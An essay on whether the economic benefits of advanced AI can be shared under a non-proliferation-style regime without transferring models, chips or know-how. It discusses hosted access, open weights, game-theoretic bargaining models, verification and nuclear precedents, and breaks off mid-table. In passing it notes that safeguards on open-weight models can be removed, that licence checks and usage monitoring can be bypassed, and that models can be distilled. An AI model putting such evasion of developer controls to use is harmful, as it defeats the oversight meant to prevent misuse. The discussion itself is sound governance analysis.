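# Whether the benefits of advanced AI can be enjoyed without transferring the technology or its key inputs

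## The question and why restrictions depend on it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means general-purpose computer models that write software, analyse documents, answer medical and legal questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. The technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

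Dangers of this kind have led some scholars to propose agreements that would keep advanced AI in a few hands. Any such agreement would exclude most states, and they will want to know what they would lose. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) ask whether a country can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology or the inputs that carry the major risks. If it can't, they argue, countries and their citizens will be reluctant to tolerate the restrictions, which would impose severe economic costs on them.

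Their example is the computer chip. If the chips that banks, hospitals and factories depend on are also good enough for advanced AI, a regime that restricts those chips also restricts the ordinary economy, and the three scholars expect it to be difficult or impossible to construct. Most AI computation now runs on specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), but this only partly solves the problem. If an advanced system needs relatively few GPUs, a state that cannot buy them may be able to use ordinary processors instead, which are less suited to AI but matter far more to the economy. Preventing this would require controlling the ordinary processors too.

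Separability here means the degree to which a country can have AI's economic benefits without the technology or inputs that carry its main risks. It may differ from one benefit to the next.

### The bargain in an NPT+ regime

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call their arrangement NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Members of an NPT+ regime limit development of the technology to a few states, which agree on norms for how they will use it. The regime compensates everyone else through some form of economic development, which for AI could include broad access to what the technology produces.

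Whether a regime can both restrict advanced AI and compensate for the restriction depends on whether the benefits can be shared without transferring the technology or its key inputs. If the only adequate compensation is the restricted technology itself, the regime cannot provide the compensation it owes without defeating its own purpose.

Lusara is an invented country with twelve million people and a middling income. Its public hospitals are short of radiologists, its software industry is small, its one university computing centre is ageing, and the leading AI models handle its national language badly. The great powers have asked its government to sign an NPT+ agreement and to promise never to build a frontier model. Lusara had no real prospect of building one anyway, so it seems to give up little by promising. But it would give up much more if keeping the promise also meant going without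 the chips for a new data centre, or paying a foreign company whatever it asks for a service that every competitor's economy depends on.

The great powers could, to a point, ignore Lusara's objections. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that export controls often don't need the consent of the states they restrict, and that the United States has imposed some on its own. But they expect pressure to loosen the controls over time. Excluded states that receive too few benefits will protest, and firms in the powerful states will lobby to sell to them. The pressure grows as the threat that justified the regime seems to recede. After the Cold War, the strict Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. So if the benefits of AI can't be separated from the technology and its key inputs, a regime could still start, but it would be harder to enforce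 and more likely to decay.

Even if the answer is yes and access to the economic benefits is guaranteed, the same scholars think there is probably no way to avoid a stratified world of "haves" and "have-nots". They add that states without the technology may want security guarantees as well as economic transfers. They also ask two questions that bear on whether non-proliferation is desirable at all: whether AI will make possible weapons against which there is no defence, and whether the temptation to take dangerous risks will persist as the technology improves. Lusara's signature does not depend on these questions in the way it depends on whether the benefits can be separated from the technology.

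### How a model is built and used

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model behaves, and describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Training sets the weights by running enormous quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which computers work through the weights to answer a question. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run inference without the original developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short further round of training to change its behaviour.

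The four key inputs to training are chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Training a single frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that chips supply. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an estimate of $78 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A single use of a model can cost a few cents, so far more actors can run a frontier model than can build one. That asymmetry is the main reason to think it possible to enjoy AI's benefits without a transfer of the technology or its key inputs.

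But the asymmetry is weaker than it looks. Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that models do better at mathematics and general reasoning when they use more compute per answer. A few cents also adds up to a national data-centre bill when multiplied across every doctor, clerk and programmer in Lusara.

There are two common ways to let others use a model. With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers, and users reach the model over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them.

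These distinctions break the general question into three narrower ones. The first is whether a state can use a model without possessing it. A Lusaran hospital could send its scans to a foreign data centre and get readings back without the model's weights ever leaving the data centre. Whether this is enough depends on how well the provider can guard the model and whether Lusara can accept relying on the provider.

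Can a supplier provide chips for using AI without also enabling the recipient to develop it? Dennis and colleagues describe compute as a flexible resource because the same chips can train a new model, fine-tune an existing one or run applications. A shipment meant for hospitals might end up in a weapons laboratory unless features of the chips, the terms of the contract or the quantity supplied prevent it.

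A supplier may not be able to provide a model's useful abilities without its dangerous ones. Lusara wants a model that reads scans, drafts contracts and teaches chemistry, but its neighbours don't want that model to help anyone make nerve agents. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of ability can be separated, because almost all modern AI rests on the same algorithms and techniques, so any sufficiently capable system is likely to have dual-use properties. Dennis and colleagues say it may be possible to leave out the abilities most relevant to national security, but they warn that this could be hard and that what remains might be worth less.

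The answers can differ, because hosted access might fully protect a model's weights while the model still gives dangerous help to anyone who phrases the request cleverly.

### What can be shared, from money to know-how

By benefit sharing, Dennis and colleagues mean attempts to help other countries gain from AI, economically or in wider social ways, and to gain sooner than they otherwise would. They sort the options into three categories: sharing the resources that go into AI development, access to finished AI systems, and the financial proceeds. "Access" here can mean anything from using a chat window to downloading a model's weights, and the difference matters greatly for a regime that restricts AI.

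*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an approach in which a developer lets people use an AI system through controlled, arm's-length interactions instead of handing the system over. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and also stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reconstructing it. This approach rests on a distinction between AI as a tool, which an owner can lend and take back, and AI as information, which nobody can retrieve once it has spread. Given that distinction, the options can be roughly ordered by how much control passes to the recipient.

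Sharing money transfers neither the technology nor its key inputs. A company could commit to donating profits above a very high threshold, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. A government could tax AI profits and raise its aid budget, or an international fund could hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Lusara could spend the proceeds on AI services or on roads. Dennis and colleagues consider this flexibility the main advantage, since recipients may prefer cash to a gift in kind of equal value. The supplier bears a cost but almost no security risk, as long as recipients cannot use the money to buy the restricted goods.

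Lusara's finance minister would worry that the payments might stop, since donors can end them whenever their voters tire of them. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Money also wouldn't give Lusara any say over the technology or any skill in using it. Still, a state might in principle accept payments in place of the technology if they were large and reliable enough. This complicates the argument that restrictions fail unless the benefits can be enjoyed without the technology, because the dispute would then be about how much donors should pay and whether their promise to pay is credible.

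The next option is to share only the finished products that AI helps to make. *Structured access* gives the example of AlphaFold, a system from the company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can use its published predictions without running the model. Lusara could likewise receive a new drug or a better seed variety without the AI that helped develop it. The supplier risks little unless the product is itself hazardous, as a list of toxins would be. It can withhold future products but cannot recall results it has already published. Lusara, however, loses the ability to ask its own questions. If a crop disease affects only Lusara and two of its neighbours, they depend on someone abroad deciding that it is worth working on.

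Hosted access provides that power. Lusaran hospitals, ministries and software firms could send any request they liked to a frontier model and pay by usage, without paying to develop anything. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in January 2025, a month of moderate use of one leading model through its API (a million tokens, or word fragments, each of input and output) cost about $18, or roughly 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Those percentages are dated because prices have been falling steeply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Lower prices don't help people who are offline, however, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

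Hosting a model appeals to suppliers because they keep control of it after people start using it. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. OpenAI kept the model on its own machines, barred uses such as targeted political advertising, monitored what users did and could cut off those who broke the rules. If a model turned out to do serious harm, the developer could narrow its scope or withdraw it, which is impossible with a downloaded copy. Users may still slip harmful requests past the monitoring. They may also train their own model on the hosted model's answers until it acquires some of the same abilities, a practice called distillation.

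The supplier's control would trouble Lusara's cabinet. Once the hospitals depend on the service, a foreign company or its government can threaten to turn it off, and the suspension of foreign access to two frontier models in June 2026 showed that this risk is real. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could coerce another by letting the dependence develop and then asking for a policy concession. Shevlane suggests that a trusted and neutral third party might one day decide which uses to permit. That would take some decisions away from the company, but it would not by itself oblige the company to keep the service running. The wish for models, data centres or chips that no foreign power can switch off is known as "sovereign AI", and each of the remaining options partly meets it.

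Under a licence, the supplier could install its model in a Lusaran data centre, with software that will not run without a valid licence key. Patient records would stay in the country, and depending on how the key worked, the service might also keep running if an undersea cable were cut. *Structured access* treats the licensed local copy as a weaker form of control than the cloud, because the weights sit in a building that Lusaran engineers can enter. The supplier can let the licence lapse, but this ends access only as long as nobody bypasses the key check. Lusara would also have to find the chips to run the model.

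A supplier cannot cut off access to an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. Lusara's university could fine-tune one on the national language and run it indefinitely, even if foreign governments objected. *The Open-Weight Paradox* stresses the benefit to countries without GPUs. They can partly get around their lack of hardware because somebody else has already paid for the training and smaller versions of the models run on conventional servers. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the paper calls this risk inseparable from the benefit. Released weights are practically impossible to recall. A supplier also cannot publish weights for Lusara alone, since a public release is equally available to treaty members, treaty violators and criminals.

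Open-weight models complicate the whole scheme. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced of them tend to trail the closed frontier by only several months. If that continues, Lusara can have models nearly as advanced as the frontier while paying only to run them, and an NPT+ agreement that allowed such releases would restrict little. If the agreement banned them, Lusara would lose models it now gets for free, and its government would count that as a reason not to sign.

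Chips give Lusara still more control, because they are not tied to any particular model. How far the supplier can restrict their use depends on whether Lusara rents or owns them. A provider that rents out computing power over the internet can grant, adjust or withdraw access. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could also classify the jobs customers run, to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. If Lusara owns the chips, the supplier can do little except stop selling replacements, unless it builds remote controls into the hardware. Dennis and colleagues say that such controls still need substantial research. The gains for Lusara are large: a data-centre industry, the capacity to serve its own population, and room to develop applications that no foreign firm would bother with. The supplier fears that enough of the same chips could be used to train a dangerous model, but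 any monitoring device that eased this fear would also subject Lusara's sovereign data centre to foreign inspection.

Training know-how, at the far end, consists of the algorithms, the procedures and the people who understand them. Most companies treat the details as core intellectual property. A supplier who teaches Lusarans to train models cannot take that knowledge back, and may be creating a competitor. Dennis and colleagues report a concern that more developers at the frontier would increase the pressure to skimp on safety testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that algorithms are easy to copy, share and steal, so the supplier has limited control over know-how in any case.

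Know-how would bring Lusara closer to independence than any other input, but it is also the easiest to waste. Its new experts may leave: reportedly, only about a fifth of the AI researchers India had trained were still working there in 2022. Those who stay will also need the other inputs, since experts can train only very limited models without chips. A supplier could therefore offer generous training courses at little risk to itself while withholding the hardware, and Lusara's government would be right to question the value of such an offer.

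## Formal theory: when a state would trade restraint for a share of the benefits

A state that gives up a technology in return for benefits gives it up early but receives the benefits over many years. It will refuse the deal unless it expects the other side to keep providing them after getting what it wanted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One party promises something that it will later have good reason not to do, and the other party can foresee this. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the problem for AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. The paper is a draft marked as preliminary.

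### Two states on one ladder

The model has a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of knowledge about AI, counted in whole units, and the leader starts G units ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. A state that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. With probability ϕ, its research also causes a failure, such as an accident or a weakness that criminals exploit. Each failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ, whoever caused it. At the end of the period, whichever state is ahead may give the other any number of its extra units.

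Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough big enough to change the strategic situation. Each discovery by the leading state has a probability θ of being that breakthrough. The breakthrough ends the race, and in every later period the winner gains τ and the other state loses κ.

Ordinary knowledge also produces income, both before and after the race ends. Each unit yields a total of α per period. If both states hold a unit, each gets α/2 from it, while the leader gets the full α from any unit that only it holds.

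Stafford and Trager work through a case in which α is 0.9 and each researcher's failures cost each state 0.25 per period on average (this is λ times ϕ). Suppose that the leader has 10 units and the laggard 8. One period then looks like this:

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Income from knowledge | 8 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 5.40 | 8 × 0.45 = 3.60 |
| Net, if both do research | 5.40 − 1 − 0.50 = 3.90 | 3.60 − 1 − 0.50 = 2.10 |
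| Net, if only the leader does | 5.40 − 1 − 0.25 = 4.15 | 3.60 − 0.25 = 3.35 |

For that period alone, both do better if the laggard sits out. The laggard gains 1.25, mostly by saving the cost of research, and the leader gains 0.25. But a laggard that sits out has no chance of winning the prize and falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, so it will want something in return.

In the deal the two scholars examine, the leader hands over one older unit each time it makes a discovery, which keeps the gap at G, and the laggard does no research. If either side breaks the deal, both abandon it for good and race, a form of enforcement game theorists call a grim trigger. The sharing ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the laggard gets nothing for that last discovery. A real agreement might require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date, or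 to disclose named milestones on a schedule.

Stafford and Trager describe the bargain as help with one technology in exchange for restraint on another, but their mathematical model contains only one technology. The shared units are steps toward transformative AI, so a laggard that receives 20 of them is 20 steps closer to it. The leader is protected because the laggard stays a fixed distance behind and does no development of its own. The model therefore suggests that a leader may sometimes be able to share benefits that can't be separated from the technology, as long as what it shares is a few steps behind its own latest technology.

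### Which gaps allow a deal

Whether the deal holds depends on what each side could gain by breaking it. In the worked case the discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so a payoff next period counts for 95% of the same payoff now. A permanent income starting next period is therefore worth 19 times its amount per period. If the leader withholds one unit, it keeps an extra 0.45 per period for as long as the laggard lacks that unit, a gain worth up to 8.55.

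Stafford and Trager find that a wide enough gap between states prevents a race only if ordinary AI knowledge isn't too valuable. When that condition holds, a state with no chance of winning either gives up or accepts whatever the leader offers, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. In the worked case, the knowledge is too valuable for the effect to hold. With ν at 0.4, a laggard with no chance of the prize spends 1 on research, expects to lose 0.25 to its own failures, and has a 0.4 chance of a discovery worth 8.55. Its expected return of 3.42 exceeds the 1.25 it spends and expects to lose, so it goes on researching until the race ends. By the same arithmetic, it would give up only if α were below about 0.33.

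When the gap between the leader and the laggard is very wide, the outcome depends on how much ordinary knowledge is worth compared with the damage from failures. If the knowledge is worth little, the laggard drops out and the leader shares nothing. If it is worth somewhat more, the laggard would keep racing, but the leader shares knowledge to stop it, because the laggard's failures would hurt the leader too. If it is worth more still, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, and because the laggard knows this, both race.

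In that last situation, a deal may still be possible if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. The two scholars call this the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, they set θ at 0.1, so a leader researching alone has a 4% chance per period of reaching transformative AI and can expect to wait 25 periods. They set τ at 1 and κ at 4, which makes winning worth 5 more per period than losing, or 95 more in total. With these numbers, both sides would keep the deal only at a gap of exactly 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard prefers to race because a single lucky discovery could draw it level. At 3 or more, the leader prefers to race because the laggard is so unlikely to overtake it.

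Higher stakes make a deal easier, which Stafford and Trager call perhaps the most surprising of their conditions. When they lower κ from 4 to 1, the difference between winning and losing drops from 95 to 38. The laggard would then give up the prize at any gap, but the leader won't share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race. A more valuable α has the opposite effect because it increases both sides' temptation to defect. Above some level, no gap permits a deal. Any regime that offers AI's economic benefits in exchange for restraint would therefore face a harder bargain the more those benefits are worth.

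The number 2 is not a forecast. The units have no agreed real-world counterpart, other parameter values allow deals at several gaps, and the conditions for the Goldilocks effect rest partly on numerical computation rather than proof. The explanation for the result, that the leader shares because it fears what the laggard would otherwise do, seems more reliable.

Lusara is so far behind that no leader expects to lose a race to it, so in the model it would get a share only if its own experiments threatened to cause damage abroad. States that could almost produce the benefits themselves are in the best position to demand a share. Small states may still benefit when larger ones bargain, as many did when near-nuclear countries insisted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantee civilian nuclear help to all its members.

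### Why payments can fail where shared knowledge works

The leader might prefer to pay the laggard not to race rather than share its knowledge. A lump sum fails if no court can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. With instalments, the leader can stop paying if the laggard cheats. But the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard does not, so the gap between them grows. As it grows, a race threatens the leader less, and the most the leader would pay falls.

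Suppose that the laggard would give up the race on its own at a gap of 10. The leader could then stop sharing benefits without provoking a race. The laggard foresees this and would break the deal at 9, while it can still credibly threaten to race. The leader foresees that and would stop sharing at 8. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two never make a deal.

Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays the same. After 20 discoveries the laggard is as close behind as on the first day, and it can still resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The leader therefore has the same reason to keep sharing as it had at the start.

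In an extension of the model, Stafford and Trager find some cases in which both kinds of deal hold and others in which only payments do. Payment deals fail when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably a long way off, because the laggard can then predict fairly confidently when the money will stop. If discoveries are rare, even a laggard one step away from losing its income can expect it to last a long time, so it has little reason to break the deal. Payments also let the gap widen, which makes the laggard less likely to rejoin the race after an unforeseen event. AI discoveries certainly come quickly at present, but people disagree about how far off transformative AI is, so the model doesn't settle which kind of deal would suit the real case.

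### Where hosted access fits

Hosted access is a third way to compensate the laggard. Stafford and Trager mention it in a footnote but don't model it, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

Sharing benefits without transferring the technology is like a payment in the respect most important in the model, because the leader's advantage can keep growing. If anything, the recipient is worse off than with a payment, because the leader can stop the benefits at any time, whereas a state keeps money it has already received.

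The model's payoffs give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose Lusara has 2 units of its own knowledge and uses another 6 through an API, while the leader has 10. Lusara earns 3.6 per period, the same as the laggard with 8 units in the table. If the leader switches the service off, Lusara's income drops to 0.9 and the leader's rises from 5.4 to 8.1, a gain of 2.7 per period. If the leader had taught Lusara those 6 units instead, it could not take them back and could only withhold the next one, for a gain of 0.45.

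This calculation leaves out the fees Lusara pays for its API calls, which the supplier would lose by cutting it off. If those fees came to more than 2.7 per period, the supplier would no longer be tempted to do so. The model also treats the income from each unit as a fixed sum that the two states split, which is too pessimistic for much of what AI does. When a Lusaran hospital reads its scans faster, for example, no American hospital loses money. A supplier might still suspend the service to extract a political concession or out of fear of misuse, but it would have less to gain commercially than in the model.

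Hosted access also gives the recipient some capabilities that it would keep if access ended. After some years, Lusara would have programmers who know how to build on AI models, records in usable form, and perhaps a smaller model distilled from the hosted one. A hosted model that writes good code could also speed up the recipient's own AI research. These gains would help preserve the recipient's threat to develop AI on its own, and would worry the supplier for the same reason. On balance, hosted access seems closer to a payment than to shared knowledge, but how close depends on how much users can learn from it.

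In the model, the leader keeps its word because the laggard could still build advanced AI itself. Restrictions on the technology and its key inputs are meant to remove that ability. The more effective they are, the less a recipient can do if the supplier stops providing the benefits, which is a problem for sharing benefits without the technology.

Something other than the recipient's threat would then have to make the supplier's promise credible. Lusara might be able to turn to a competing supplier. The supplier might deposit money with a neutral party and lose the deposit if it broke its promise. A state with an AI programme might suspend the programme in stages without dismantling it, so that it could resume work if the benefits stopped. Reputation would also help, at least while the supplier still needed other agreements. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that major powers have incentives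 to stop providing the inducements that sustain a non-proliferation regime, and that such regimes need to be central to those powers' foreign policy. A treaty can make withdrawal embarrassing and slow, but no higher authority can force a great power to keep supplying a service.

### Two players, no leaks and no risk from sharing

With one leader and one laggard, a deal that satisfies both countries ends the race. In reality there are two leading countries, a number of middling ones and many like Lusara. A second leader would help Lusara with the commitment problem, since a supplier that cut Lusara off would push it toward the other leader. But having two leaders would also weaken restraint, because each could win customers and allies by handing over more than the agreement allowed. A leader that shares knowledge with one laggard also has to consider who else that laggard might pass it to.

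In the model, knowledge moves only when the leader hands it over. In practice, distillation, theft and open-weight releases can move it without the leader's consent. These leaks keep the laggard close behind, which preserves its threat and, in the model, gives the leader a reason to bargain. But they also give away knowledge the leader had hoped to trade, and they can bring the laggard so close that it would rather race. In the worked case, the laggard prefers to race at a gap of 1.

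The most doubtful assumption is that shared knowledge carries no risk. Stafford and Trager reason that the leader has already tested what it shares, so the laggard avoids the leader's mistakes. This is reasonable for a proven way of using AI to balance an electricity grid, for example, but much less so for a general-purpose model, which the recipient can turn to uses the leader never tried, including weapons. If each transfer brought its own chance of a failure, the leader would lose part of what it gains by keeping the laggard out of research, and some deals that work in the model would no longer work.

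In a companion paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. When the rivalry is only moderate, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard deploys a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing that helped it catch up could therefore cause the reckless deployment that the deal was meant to prevent. A large one-off transfer might carry this risk, but the one-for-one deal in *The IAEA Solution* should avoid it because it keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant.

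The basic model also assumes that both states know exactly how far apart they are, whereas real governments have to guess. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on how far apart the states turn out to be. An inspectorate that measured the gap accurately could therefore make a deal easier or harder to reach. For example, a laggard that discovered it was closer than it had thought might decide to race.

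Even a deal that suits both players could be bad for everyone else. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that they can assess the welfare only of states that might join the race. They write that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research may be better for humanity than a sharing agreement. For other technologies, a deal that slows progress could harm third parties more than it helps them.

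### Whether each side can check on the other

A deal also depends on whether the leader expects the laggard to cheat. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It can't make much use of its discoveries without revealing the research, and a failure in its laboratories would expose it, but it might still reach transformative AI before the leader. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share the benefits. In other cases the laggard has no incentive to cheat even without monitoring, for instance when transformative AI is likely to take a long time or when failures are common and damaging.

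In another extension, the laggard can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so it can't demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader hands over a unit every K periods. The gap between them then varies with the leader's luck. If the leader has a long run of bad luck, the laggard can draw level, and the leader will have nothing to hand over when the next unit falls due. The laggard can't tell whether the leader has been unlucky or is withholding a discovery, so the deal breaks down. Stafford and Trager still find that such deals can hold when the chance and value of each discovery are moderate and transformative AI is likely to be many discoveries away.

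These results are encouraging, but each extension hides information from only one side. The hidden-research case also depends on the laggard being unable to exploit its secret discoveries. That is plausible for a commercial product, but less so for a code-breaking tool that an intelligence agency uses secretly. The two scholars say that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice, but they think such cheating would usually be visible in hiring and purchasing. They also suggest that a little undetected cheating might help, since it could persuade laggards to join agreements they would otherwise refuse.

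Arms control research gives a less hopeful account of monitoring. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so being dual-use explains little about which agreements succeed. Two features explain more. One is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly one version can be converted into the other. When military and civilian activity are hard to tell apart, states need closer monitoring to catch violations.

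The other feature is integration, or how widely the technology runs through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who examine a technology with few uses learn little about anything else. If it is everywhere, the same inspection may reveal weaknesses in other weapons or the trade secrets of whole industries, and states will want to keep the inspectors out. The two features combine as follows:

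| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects. States can often rely on their own intelligence. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities. Example: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Modest prospects. States watch from a distance or put tight limits on inspections. Example: warships | A "dead zone" in which states reject most options. Example: cyber weapons |

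Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, splitting some of them by period to make 29 episodes. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. This count may overstate the support for the theory, because only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which few governments probably ever wanted to limit by treaty.

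Technologies that moved between categories are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked for inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed.

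In space, by contrast, arms control became harder as the technology developed. Early satellites had narrow and recognisable purposes, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it, and by then satellites served many military and commercial users. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also changed over these years, so technology doesn't fully explain the outcomes, but records of the talks show that officials worried about these features of the technology.

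### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI to look alike from the outside, with any sign of a system's purpose hidden in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings to judge what it was for. But AI is likely to be built into so many weapons and products that states would fear what else an inspection might reveal. Their argument seems right for an agreement about what AI systems may do once they are in use.

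An agreement could restrict something narrower, such as training frontier models. Few organisations can afford to do this, so training on its own resembles technologies with few uses. States have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections of such technologies, even when civilian and military activity looked the same. But data centres, unlike enrichment plants, are not isolated. The same building may serve banks and ministries, and an inspector who learned enough to verify a training run might also learn algorithms its owner keeps as trade secrets.

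AI could also arguably be classed with warships, among the technologies that are widespread but easy to observe, if the size or power consumption of a large training run would reveal it. Observers would still not know whether an army had ordered the run. But detecting it might be enough for an NPT+ agreement, because Lusara would promise not to train a frontier model for any purpose. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from use, but could ignore the harder distinction between military and civilian purposes. This argument weakens if future models need less compute to train, because the runs would be easier to hide.

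Chips are the most contested case. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, and they say most of the technologies they left out would count as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They add that states have had little to gain from mutual limits on such things, so the absence of past agreements proves little. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) think that AI is probably harder to monitor than nuclear technology, but that chips may be an important exception. They describe a ledger that would track every chip used in certain kinds of training. They also note that tracking goods between states is less invasive than monitoring what happens inside them, which would ease the fear of disclosure. But a ledger would show only where a chip is, so it would not establish how the owner uses it.

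So the dead-zone label fits AI as a whole better than it fits the largest training runs. The history of missiles suggests that the category can also change with the choices designers and governments make. A chip that could run models but was useless for training them would make violations easier to spot, much as the missile silos did.

For technologies that stay in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities. States would keep the technology but agree not to use it in certain ways, and others would watch for the effects. This avoids most of the monitoring problem, although violations would be detected only after they had done damage. It would also change the bargain, because Lusara would no longer have to give up the technology and the great powers would have no restriction to compensate it for.

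### Sharing power as well as benefits

Some states might refuse any package of benefits, however generous. Sharing benefits leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, whereas sharing power shifts it towards the receiver. Medicines and monitored access to a model are benefits, while the weights of a frontier model, offensive weapons or a veto over what the leader builds next are power. The distinction isn't sharp, since a large enough irrevocable payment is also a kind of power.

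The argument for sharing power is strongest when a state has a great deal to give up. Suppose that the United States asked China to stop developing its most advanced systems. Chinese leaders would want assurance that the United States would keep its side of the bargain once it had built something that no rival could match. By then it could stop payments and switch off APIs without fear of the consequences. Stafford and Trager's model doesn't solve this problem, because neither state has any moves left after one of them reaches transformative AI. In their worked case, the laggard then loses 4 per period for ever, or 76 in all, and nothing in the deal obliges the winner to compensate it. A state in that position might accept only something that the leader couldn't take back. Otherwise, it might consider sabotaging the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive.

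One objection is that giving a rival the model's weights recreates the risk that the agreement was supposed to reduce. The rival can remove the safeguards, adapt the model for its own weapons or lose it to thieves. Two states would then hold the most dangerous systems, each with a reason to keep improving its own.

Giving partners votes or vetoes looks more promising because it doesn't spread model weights. A partner might help decide how developers test a new model, or whether they train the next one. But the state that owns the data centres could ignore the vote, so the commitment problem returns. A veto is more useful to a partner that can enforce it, for example by withholding machinery that the chip industry needs, but few countries have such leverage.

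Offering power to near rivals because of the threat they pose could also encourage some of the racing that the offer was meant to stop. If a laggard at a gap of 3 gets nothing and one at a gap of 2 gets a deal, the first has a strong reason to speed up before negotiations begin. Lusara has no programme to speed up and nothing to withhold, so it is unlikely to be offered power and will have to judge the benefits it is offered by how well someone else can guarantee them.

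## Nuclear power: fuel and reactors without enrichment

Governments have made and judged guarantees of this kind in civilian nuclear power for about seventy years. A few states that can make bomb material sell reactors and fuel to many that can't. South Korea runs more than 20 power reactors and has no enrichment plant, so a state can have the electricity without the most dangerous part of the technology. It is less clear why some states accept this arrangement and others refuse it, or whether those that accept it will continue to.

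### Why reactors don't require the sensitive steps

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the variety that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion, and the first few per cent take most of the effort, so making reactor fuel is already roughly two-thirds of the work of making bomb material. Reactors also provide a second route to a bomb, because they turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium. The plutonium stays mixed into intensely radioactive spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. A state that buys finished fuel abroad, and stores the spent fuel or sends it back, can run reactors without enrichment or reprocessing.

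### The 1946 plan and its "denatured" fuel

In January 1946 the United States government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Its technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bomb. Their work led to the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

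The advisers doubted that inspectors could police dangerous plants in national hands, so they wanted an international authority to own and run them. But they also thought that an international monopoly over everything atomic would chafe until countries stopped supporting it, which is close to what Emery-Xu and colleagues fear about restrictions on AI. They therefore looked for activities that could not contribute to a weapon, whatever the operators intended, and proposed leaving those to nations and private firms. They divided the field like this:

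| Open to nations and firms | Reserved for the international authority |
|---|---|
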